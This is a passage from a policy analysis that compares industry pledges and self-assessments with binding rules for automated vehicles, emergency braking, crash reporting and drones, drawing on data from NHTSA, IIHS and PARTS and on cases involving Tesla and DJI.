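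Safety certifiers differ from the emissions auditors in Gujarat in two ways. A certifier whose mark insurers and buyers rely on has a reputation to protect, which may keep it stricter than a small auditing firm. But its leniency is harder to detect. Someone can catch a false emissions reading by measuring the chimney again, while a certifier reviewing a long written argument that a vehicle is safe has to use judgement, and it is hard to show that the judgement was too generous. On balance, a certificate bought by the firm it covers is weak evidence of safety unless somebody else assigns the certifier or rechecks a sample of its work. A public agency could do either without writing its own technical standard.

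### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical makers' Responsible Care programme is a well-studied example of the clubs and labels described in economic theory. Members promised to follow codes of conduct on pollution and safety, but the early programme had no explicit sanctions for those that did not. King and Lenox concluded in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a programme without sanctions is hard to keep effective. Lenox found that members improved more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

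Slow improvement might reflect which companies joined rather than the effect of membership, since a company with persistent pollution problems has more use for a respectable label. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the two explanations with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used characteristics of a company's other plants as instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether the company joins but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. The result was still unfavourable to the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) group it with King and Lenox's as evidence that the programme was counter-productive, though they note that other researchers defend voluntary programmes "with equal conviction". A weakness of the method is that a company that runs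 its other plants badly may run this one badly for the same reasons.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined accidents at chemical plants and came to a more favourable view of the programme. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while its pollution drifts over other people. If so, voluntary programmes should work best against accidents that are expensive for the member company.

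The association later tightened the programme. By 2002 it was replacing the old codes with a management system and a security programme that required third-party verification, and from 2005 members had to obtain outside certification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also observes that successful programmes tend to combine outside pressure with impartial checks. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement of the reform's effect. A fair test would compare members and non-members before and after 2005 and account for other changes in the industry. Certification would also have the same problem as auditing in Gujarat if members hired their own certifiers.

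Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept commitments to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that commits under threat may mainly want the regulator to leave it alone. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Because facilities chose whether to commit, the study is weaker causal evidence than the inspection trials, but it suggests that surveillance makes voluntary commitments more reliable and that these commitments achieve least at the sites with the worst records. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement.

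### How far the results carry over

The inspection results apply most directly to industrial robots, because the same agency inspects the same kinds of workplace. Manufacturers made up 57% of the federal trial's sample, and Li and Singleton found the clearest effect in manufacturing. However, the trials counted all serious injuries, including falls and strained backs, and inspectors have no robot-specific rule to check. The effect on robot injuries could therefore be larger or smaller than the 4% to 9% reduction in all serious injuries. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) reports figures cited by six senators showing that OSHA carried out 23,531 inspections from April to September 2025, 20% fewer than in the same months of 2024. Publicity should work better in unionized car plants than in warehouses without a union.

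How well these findings apply to drones depends largely on the operator. A parcel delivery company has maintenance bases, training records and managers responsible for them, so an FAA inspector can examine it much as OSHA examines a factory. A photographer with one drone has little to inspect and belongs to no trade association that could expel him. Publicity about a penalty might worry a delivery company but would probably have little effect on most small operators. The Gujarat finding matters more for manufacturers, because self-declaration under the proposed Part 108 would give them even more control over the result than the plants had over their auditors. The FAA could counter this by retesting a random sample of the drones on sale.

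The percentages from OSHA's trials mean very little for self-driving cars. A factory inspection changes one factory, but a correction to driving software can reach a whole fleet, so one inspection might prevent many crashes or none, depending on its quality. NHTSA also has no driving-competency standard for an inspector to enforce. Robotaxi crashes already attract national news coverage, so an official press release would add less than it did for a local factory. The evidence on auditors transfers better, because a developer seeking an outside opinion on its safety argument usually hires the reviewer itself. Short and Toffel's findings probably transfer too, and they imply that a developer's voluntary commitments deserve more trust when the developer has a good record and NHTSA is watching it closely.

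## Automatic emergency braking: an industry pledge followed by a federal rule

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) offers the closest available comparison between a pledge and a binding rule on the same automated function. NHTSA followed the carmakers' 2016 pledge with a 2024 rule that requires a much more capable system. The comparison is uneven because carmakers have completed the pledge but don't have to comply with the rule until 2029 at the earliest. It also concerns systems that assist a human driver, not driverless cars. An AEB system monitors the road ahead with radar, cameras or lasers, warns the driver of an imminent crash, and brakes if the driver does too little.

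### The terms of the pledge

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, brokered the pledge with NHTSA. Ten carmakers joined in September 2015 and ten more in March 2016, together representing over 99% of the US new-car market. According to a fact sheet from NHTSA (2016), they pledged to make AEB standard on "virtually all" vehicles up to 8,500 pounds by September 2022, and on virtually all trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds by September 2025. For the lighter vehicles, "virtually all" came to mean 95% of those a carmaker built in the year starting on the deadline. Cars with manual gearboxes got two extra years.

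The performance requirement was low. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two IIHS track tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the target would pass. The system did not have to detect pedestrians. Each automaker attested that its own systems met the requirement.

Outsiders could still follow progress fairly closely. Automakers reported their figures every year, NHTSA and IIHS published them for each company, and the product-testing group Consumer Reports made its own count of models. When NHTSA released the first results, Consumer Reports pointed out that the technology was standard on only 19% of 2017 models. Three years later it singled out Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, as far behind and called on the company to explain how it would catch up, according to IIHS's *10 automakers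 fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020).

The monitoring had a gap because a firm could stop reporting once it reached 95%. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) records that Honda reached 96% and then fell to 93% because of supply problems. BMW and Tesla sent no figures that year, so a similar fall there would have gone unnoticed.

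### Adoption by firm

The table combines published figures from NHTSA and IIHS. Each column covers the twelve months through August, and the firms appear roughly in the order they reached 95%.

| Share of light vehicles built with AEB (%) | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100* | 100* |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
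| Volvo | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| BMW | 58 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99* | 99* |
| Subaru | 47 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Toyota | 56 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+* |
| Hyundai | 9 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Mazda | 24 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Ford | 2 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Honda | 30 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
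| Nissan | 14 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 99 or more |
| Stellantis (Fiat Chrysler) | 6 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96* |
| Kia | 5 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Maserati | 30 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

\* Carried over from an earlier report.

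Ten firms had met the target by August 2020, and the last five met it only in the final year. Of those five, General Motors mattered most because it built 2.8 million vehicles for the US market in the 2017 production year. Jaguar Land Rover's zero for 2020 is misleading, because Consumer Reports found AEB standard on all its 2021 models. The company had not attested that its systems met the pledge's requirements.

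Automakers took longer to add automatic emergency braking to large pickups and vans. In 2020, Ford had equipped 62% of its vehicles above 8,500 pounds, Fiat Chrysler 11% and Nissan 9%, while General Motors and Mercedes-Benz had equipped none. By August 2023, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had equipped all of theirs, Ford 78%, Stellantis 47% and General Motors 6%.

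On 2 December 2026, IIHS reported the results for the final deadline in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Stellantis had put AEB on every heavier-class vehicle it built in the year to August 2026. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had met the goal earlier, and the other fifteen firms make no vehicles in that class for the US market.

The 2016 fact sheet described a commitment to put AEB on virtually all heavier trucks. By 2023, however, IIHS was judging the second stage by a manufacturer's entire production, so its many cars could offset trucks without AEB. General Motors already met that standard when 94% of its heavier vehicles had no AEB. It may well have equipped the rest since, but meeting the standard does not show that it did.

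### The federal standard

Congress ordered a binding rule in the infrastructure law of November 2021. NHTSA proposed one in 2023 and issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. From September 2029, it covers every new car and light truck up to 10,000 pounds, with no 5% allowance. Small manufacturers get another year.

In track tests, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and must also avoid pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. Beyond the tested speeds, the system must still apply the brakes at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. Two more tests check that the system does not brake unnecessarily, and it must alert the driver when a fault or a blocked sensor has degraded it. A car at 62 mph carries about six times as much kinetic energy as it does at 25 mph, a speed at which the pledge allowed a collision.

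The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main trade group, petitioned NHTSA for changes, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. They asked the agency to allow contact at about 6 mph, to pass a car that succeeded in, for example, five of seven test runs, and to permit a switch for turning the system off. NHTSA (2024) refused all three requests and granted only clarifications and minor corrections.

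NHTSA and the Alliance disagreed mainly about whether the standard was "practicable", as the law requires. The Alliance noted that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 research had avoided contact at every speed and scenario, and even that one had failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA answered that this vehicle sold for less than the market average, and that the law allows standards that force carmakers to develop new technology. It also cited IIHS tests at 43.5 mph, in which the share of vehicles avoiding the target on every run rose from 10% to 56% between model years 2023 and 2024. NHTSA's case was more convincing for moderate speeds, but it had little evidence for 62 mph.

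The Alliance also complained that the cars in NHTSA's 2023 tests had been built only to the level of the 2016 pledge. If that is right, some automakers had treated the pledge's minimum as a design target, which is a drawback of setting it so low.

According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the Alliance sued in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. Three days later the incoming Trump administration froze recent rules for review, and in February the court paused the case at the government's request. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a two-year extension.

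The proposal followed on 24 November 2026, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until the agency finalizes the change. Major carmakers would then have until September 2031 and small ones until September 2032. NHTSA is also asking for data on practicability and the dangers of unexpected braking, so it could change more than the deadline.

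Morrison, NHTSA's head, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because carmakers had already received more than five years. The group, an alliance of safety organizations and insurers, finds it odd that the same department is hurrying along driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. That comparison is weak because a robotaxi can carry sensors too expensive for a family car.

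Its objection to the length of the delay is stronger. The difficulties NHTSA describes occur at high speed and in poor light, yet the proposal would postpone the whole standard. The 2021 law allows a phase-in, so NHTSA could keep the 2029 date for the easier tests and postpone only the hardest ones.

### Which route was faster

Carmakers took about seven and a half years from March 2016 to meet the pledge's target for lighter vehicles. The federal rule will have taken nearly eight years from the 2021 law if NHTSA keeps the 2029 deadline, or nearly ten with the extension. The difference in time is small, but the pledge started more than five years earlier, and millions of buyers got some form of AEB well before the pledge's deadline.

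In 2016 NHTSA estimated that 2025 was the earliest realistic date for a rule, which was probably optimistic. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all of them late. Its workforce fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

Experiments on voluntary programmes suggest that the pledge may have slowed the rule by making it seem less urgent. NHTSA did not propose an AEB standard for light vehicles until Congress told it to. But given the agency's record on rules that Congress had ordered, it probably would not have moved much sooner without the pledge.

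### Forecasts and measured reductions

The best-known estimates of the benefits of the pledge and the rule are forecasts. In 2016 IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and it later raised this to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries. These estimates depend on how quickly carmakers would have fitted AEB without the pledge, which nobody could observe. For FMVSS 127, NHTSA forecasts at least 360 lives saved and 24,000 injuries prevented each year. The two forecasts cannot be compared directly, because the IIHS figures are totals for years when few cars on the road had AEB, while NHTSA's are annual figures for a rule in effect. If NHTSA's forecast is right, a two-year delay would result in about 720 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improve their systems before the deadline.

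The best measurements come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers voluntarily share data with NHTSA through the nonprofit MITRE. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states.

The analysts did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used crashes in which a car was struck from behind as a stand-in for exposure, since a car's own AEB should have little effect on how often other drivers run into it. Cars with AEB struck another vehicle from behind 115,248 times and were struck 364,432 times, or about 32 strikes for every 100 times struck. The figure for cars without AEB was 76, so the raw rate was 58% lower with AEB. After adjusting for drivers, roads and the tendency of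 newer cars to crash less, PARTS estimated that AEB cut these crashes by 49%. The method overstates the benefit if sudden automatic braking makes a car more likely to be hit from behind, although PARTS cites comparisons using actual mileage that support the method.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55%, and those with serious or fatal injuries by 42%. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports similar results from separate data. It found 53% fewer rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles, but only 38% fewer with medium and heavy trucks and 41% fewer with motorcycles.

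These large effects come from AEB, not from the pledge. They also reflect the systems that carmakers sold, many of which exceeded the pledge's minimum. PARTS found AEB less effective on models that had failed NHTSA's rating tests and more effective on newer cars (52% for model years 2021 to 2023, compared with 46% for 2015 to 2017).

Automatic emergency braking has helped pedestrians much less. PARTS found that it reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9% (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%). IIHS noted in 2022 that most pedestrian systems worked poorly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common. The pledge had no pedestrian requirement, so the federal standard has the most to add in protecting pedestrians.

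### Why carmakers kept the pledge

The prospect of a federal rule explains less of the industry's adoption of automatic emergency braking than the theory of voluntary agreements suggests. Ten firms had installed it in 95% of their new vehicles more than a year before Congress ordered a rule, and NHTSA had said publicly in 2016 that a rule was unlikely before 2025. A distant threat may have helped persuade firms to sign the pledge, but it can hardly explain why they installed the systems when they did.

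The pledge's deadline seems to have influenced the slower carmakers. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each increased the share of their vehicles with automatic emergency braking by 24 to 26 percentage points in the final year, and Maserati and Porsche both finished at 96%, just above the pledge's threshold. This pattern would be unlikely if the feature had simply been spreading because it was popular. But there was no comparable group of carmakers outside the pledge, so nobody can say how much later these firms would have acted without it.

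Safety ratings probably did more to raise quality. IIHS reported in 2022 that most makers' standard systems earned its "superior" rating, although the pledge required only "advanced". It then introduced a harder test. Only three of the first ten small SUVs did well in April 2024, but 22 of the next 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). The ratings may not account for all of the improvement, because the two groups contained different kinds of vehicle and carmakers were also preparing for FMVSS 127 by then.

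Heavy pickups and vans provide a rough check on what the pledge achieved without ratings, because IIHS did not test crash avoidance in these work vehicles until 2026. They had been under the pledge for a decade, yet IIHS (2026) found that marginal and poor ratings were common. Weight may be part of the reason, since PARTS finds AEB less effective on heavier vehicles. But at least one vehicle performed well in each test, so better systems were feasible. The pledge got the equipment installed, but without ratings manufacturers were under less pressure to make it work well.

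There is only indirect evidence that AEB became cheaper. It spread from Tesla and Mercedes-Benz to Toyota and Hyundai within a few years, and a car priced below the market average nearly passed the federal tests in 2023. But Porsche and Maserati, whose customers could easily afford it, were among the last to install it. Small production runs may have made the engineering expensive per car, or the two firms may have had no reason to hurry.

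Whatever the exact cost, the pledge required a modest braking system that many buyers already expected. When NHTSA later required a system that could stop a car for a pedestrian at night, the carmakers' trade group challenged the rule in court.

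## Compliance records of self-driving car companies

Carmakers in the braking pledge reported a percentage that outsiders could track each year. NHTSA's Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), the main voluntary scheme for self-driving cars, has no comparable figure, so outsiders can measure little besides participation. Binding requirements leave a fuller record, though most of them also concern documents rather than driving.

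### Who published a safety assessment

In August 2026 the index on NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page linked to 26 live assessments and named nine more companies whose links no longer worked. The live total overstates participation because it includes Apple, which gave up its car project in 2024, and Ike, a trucking start-up that Nuro bought in 2020. Live and dead links together cover 35 companies, just over half as many as the 66 that held California testing permits in July 2020.

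NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lists the companies that must file crash reports, in roughly alphabetical order. Of the first 80, only 15 had a live Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA). That figure understates participation among the developers of automated driving systems for whom the VSSA is meant, because many of the 80 make only parts or Level 2 systems. But the robotaxi developer Avride and the driverless trucking company Gatik are also missing from the index. So is Tesla, which in August was weeks away from putting a car with no steering wheel into commercial service. Most other prominent driverless developers, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro, have published assessments.

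Tesla may well have stayed out of the scheme because a company loses little by doing so. The main exception is in states that require permits, since some of them read the assessment before issuing one. Expense can hardly explain Tesla's absence. In *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a filing to renew the scheme, NHTSA estimates that an assessment takes 600 hours of work, or about $70,600 in labour. The agency also cut its forecast of new assessments from 20 a year to four.

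Publishing an assessment commits a company to very little. NHTSA describes the document as a "high-level summary" that lets a company present its approach without revealing intellectual property. Each company chooses the format and wording, and some use a safety page on their website. NHTSA acknowledges that no single standard exists for measuring how a company handles any of the guidance's twelve safety elements. A developer that merely asserts that it tests thoroughly will appear in the index alongside one that explains its testing in detail. NHTSA expects a participant to publish only once in three years, by which time the company may have replaced much of the software it described.

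Adoption of the industry's technical standards is even harder to measure. A developer can say that it follows UL 4600 without publishing its safety argument. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE, issues best practices on subjects such as safety driver training. Neither UL 4600 nor these best practices have a public index like NHTSA's, so the evidence is mostly companies' own statements.

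In December 2024, NHTSA proposed a more demanding voluntary programme, the *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024), or AV STEP. Applicants would need an independent assessment of their safety case and of their conformity with industry standards. Participants would then have to report to NHTSA regularly and after certain events, and the agency would publish much of the material. In return, companies whose vehicles did not meet the federal standards could use an exemption process designed for ADS. The proposal includes the audits and disclosure that club theory recommends, along with a benefit available only to participants. But NHTSA said that admission would not be an assurance of safety, because no available test could settle whether an ADS was safe.

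### The crash reporting order

Since 2021, the Standing General Order (SGO) has required the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes on public roads if an ADS or Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. A company must report within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, if an air bag deployed, or if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the same deadline applies if any vehicle had to be towed away. Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly and do not have to report less serious Level 2 crashes.

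These terms come from the amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the amendment ended the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes and a separate ten-day report. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes most of the other changes.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Report within one or five days | Report within five days |
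| Minor ADS crashes | Monthly, with no minimum damage | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000 or the ADS vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a tow-away | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Months without a crash | Company files a report anyway | Nothing due |
| Crashes involving two reporting companies | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information |

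Most of these changes are sensible. Monthly forms confirming that nothing had happened did not improve safety, and the $1,000 threshold mainly removes cases in which another driver lightly bumped an ADS vehicle. Dropping Level 2 tow-aways is harder to defend, since a car can be wrecked without an air bag going off. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order, which one of President Trump's transition teams had recommended scrapping, but complained that the amendment did not meaningfully address underreporting. Because the criteria changed, a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 doesn't show that crashes fell.

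A company can obey the order and still underreport crashes, because the reporting deadline starts when the company has notice of a crash, not when the crash happens. Notice includes vehicle data, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified the claim. But a carmaker whose vehicles send back little data may never hear of a crash, and NHTSA does not require it to look for crashes. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data links may therefore report more crashes than one that relies on customer reports.

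A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The largest developers could afford the maximum, but it would still be a significant expense. Actual penalties have been far smaller. In 2024, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, agreed to pay $1.5 million, about 1% of the current maximum, over incomplete reports of a crash.

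### Tesla's late crash reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting, AQ25002, on 19 August 2025. In *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), NHTSA lists 123 Tesla reports and says it had found numerous reports filed several months or more after the crash. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. It filed many of the late reports in a single batch. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

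Whether Tesla broke the order depends on where the information was during those months. If a car's communication module failed to send data, Tesla may have had no notice until somebody complained. If the data reached Tesla's servers and no employee looked at it, the broad definition of notice makes Tesla's position much weaker. NHTSA asked about both possibilities, requesting a history of system outages, details of faulty modules, and the date an employee first learned of certain crashes.

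The penalty would reach its maximum after about 5,000 days of violations. If NHTSA treated each of the 123 reports as a separate violation, Tesla would reach that maximum if the reports were an average of 41 days late.

NHTSA narrowed the audit in its early weeks. In the first version of *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 25 September, the agency said it had received information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might not have reported to NHTSA. It told the company to list every such crash since August 2021. In the revised *Information Request* of 10 October, NHTSA dropped that demand and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not support. The agency did ask Tesla to explain why it had not reported one crash that killed four people. A description of Tesla's procedures is a poor substitute for the list, which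 would have directly measured what was missing, because those procedures had apparently failed.

Tesla sent its first answers on 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", arguing that they would show competitors how it finds and investigates incidents. By January 2026 Tesla was also answering inquiries into traffic violations by its driving software and into faulty door handles. According to Electrek (2026), it told NHTSA that the volume of requests was "unduly burdensome" and affected the quality of its answers. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome or a penalty in the sixteen months since it opened the audit. So far, the case shows that the agency can notice late reports and demand an explanation, but not that it will penalize a company for them.

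### The Cybercab and self-certification

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of two-seat Cybercabs, and told NHTSA it had certified that they met all applicable federal standards. The agency opened an inquiry the same day. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles that have no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

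The dispute is over which requirements are "applicable" to a vehicle, which a carmaker must decide before certifying it. A carmaker might argue, for instance, that a rule about what a driver can see in a mirror does not apply to a car without a driver. NHTSA says it will examine how far Tesla relied on such reasoning. The agency is rewriting the standards for driverless vehicles and has begun eight rulemakings, on subjects including brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports NHTSA's position that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes.

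Tesla could instead have asked NHTSA for an exemption, a slower route open to companies whose vehicles do not meet a standard. The agency's chief counsel, quoted by Automotive Dive, said exemptions have an "integral role" while the rules are being rewritten. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox applied for one and won approval in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla has a reasonable argument that a brake pedal is useless in a car that nobody drives, and NHTSA evidently agrees, since it has proposed dropping the requirement. But if Tesla is allowed to act on that argument before the rule changes, Zoox gained nothing by asking permission, and the next company will have less reason to ask.

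NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered them but that the public version of its response contains no information, so the public cannot yet judge the company's reasoning. The cars were already carrying paying customers when NHTSA began its examination, whereas type approval would have required an examination beforehand.

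The federal standards still contain no test of driving competence, so neither possible result would settle whether the Cybercab drives safely. A company generally needs no federal approval to put an ADS on the road in an ordinary car that meets the standards. Adding a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors to the Cybercab would remove most of Tesla's legal difficulty without improving how well the software drives.

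### California's permits and disengagement reports

California comes closer to regulating the driving itself. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A permit can limit where and when the system operates. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, could drive only on highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph, and not on city streets or in construction zones, heavy rain or fog, according to permit conditions quoted in a footnote to NHTSA's AV STEP proposal. These conditions largely reflect what the system was designed to do, but once they are in a permit, the company cannot relax them without telling the DMV. The DMV can also suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise in October 2023 after accusing the company of withholding information about a crash.

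The state's best-known compliance filing is the disengagement report. Each year, companies with testing permits have had to report how many times the technology failed or safety required the driver to take over, and how many miles they drove in autonomous mode. Journalists used the two numbers to rank companies by miles per disengagement, but the reports could not support such a ranking.

Apple's report for 2018 shows why disengagement rates are hard to compare. Counting every takeover, its cars drove about 1.1 miles between disengagements. Counting only the disengagements Apple considered important, the figure for the second half of the period was about 2,000 miles. The rule allowed both counts because someone has to judge whether safety required a takeover. Companies also tested on different roads. A company that tested on difficult city streets would look worse than one that tested on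 an empty highway, even if its software was better.

The reports also covered less driving as the industry matured. They applied only to testing, so they left out Waymo's trips under its deployment permit and the many miles that Tesla owners drove with Level 2 software, which the state does not treat as autonomous. The measure also created a bad incentive, since a company could improve its figure by encouraging safety drivers to intervene later.

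California has been moving toward evidence that is harder to manipulate. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the annual disengagement report with more frequent reports on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has also allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. A police officer's record of a car running a red light is better evidence than the company's judgement about whether a takeover mattered, though the number of violations recorded will depend on how many officers are around to see them.

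### What good paperwork shows about safety

A bad reporting record is more informative than a good one. A company that learns of serious crashes months late cannot have used them to correct its software in the meantime. In its first letter to Tesla, NHTSA called crash reports critical to its own search for defects, the manufacturer's ability to identify problems, and the public's access to safety information. Late reports weaken all three, even if the cars drive well.

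A complete and punctual record shows that a company can detect its crashes and is willing to disclose them, but a company can have such a record however many crashes it has. Complete reporting may even make a careful company look worse than a rival that collects less data, so a regulator that penalized high crash counts would be punishing good reporting. The published reports also omit some information outsiders need to judge a crash, because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the crash narrative and whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions.

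The most serious omission is that NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Robotaxi operators know their mileage precisely, and one extra line on the monthly form would let the agency calculate a crash rate for driverless vehicles.

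## Compliance records of drone operators and users of industrial robots

NHTSA can list by name the companies that must report robotaxi crashes, but the FAA oversees a much larger and less visible group. In November 2025 it had 453,635 commercial drone registrations and 371,334 recreational ones, not counting owners who never registered (DroneXL, 2026). Industrial robots also have many users, from carmakers with hundreds of robot arms to workshops with one. No regulator can closely watch this many users, so compliance depends heavily on what the machine allows and on whether anyone would notice a violation.

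### Campaigns, clubs and DJI's geofence

The FAA's mildest tool is education. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* describes the agency's annual Drone Safety Day, which encourages drone users to learn the rules. The effect of such campaigns is hard to measure, because the people who take part would probably have read the rules anyway.

Model-aircraft clubs have their own safety codes, which federal law has made partly binding. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Drones* (2024), the law's exception for recreational flying covers flights within a club's guidelines. A club can correct a member who flies dangerously at its field, but someone who buys a drone online may never meet a club member or read a club's code.

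The most powerful voluntary measure was geofencing by the Chinese manufacturer DJI. Its drones made more than 96% of the US flights that researchers analysed for the FAA in 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. In 2013 DJI began programming its drones to stay away from airports, and it later added other zones. Fortune (2015) reports that the drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas, warned the pilot, and would not take off in a restricted area or fly into one. Pilots with verified accounts could unlock some of the zones themselves.

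On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its US no-fly zones into warnings that a pilot can ignore. The change covered most of the company's consumer and enterprise drones and followed a similar one in Europe (DJI, 2025). DJI said that pilots could get the FAA's permission to fly near an airport almost instantly, but then had to wait for DJI staff to review a separate request to unlock the drone. It also said that the delays were worst for rescue teams and that its zones did not always match the FAA's.

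Those complaints were fair, but DJI might have addressed them by unlocking a drone automatically once the FAA had approved the flight. The company also presented the change as consistent with the aims of Remote ID, the FAA's compulsory identification signal. If Remote ID did influence the decision, a binding rule that can help the police find a pilot contributed to the removal of a voluntary safeguard, the geofence, that prevented the flight. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) notes that pilots of drones under 250 grams can switch Remote ID off, so the lightest models have lost the geofence without a reliable replacement.

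Software limits should work best against accidental violations. In confidential safety reports collected by NASA, one hobbyist describes a drone that climbed past 400 feet while he was switching flight modes. A commercial pilot flew too high because an app showed a different limit from the one in his authorization. A fine would have done little to prevent either error. But pilots who break the rules on purpose can download software that disables DJI's limits.

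### How often drones fly too high

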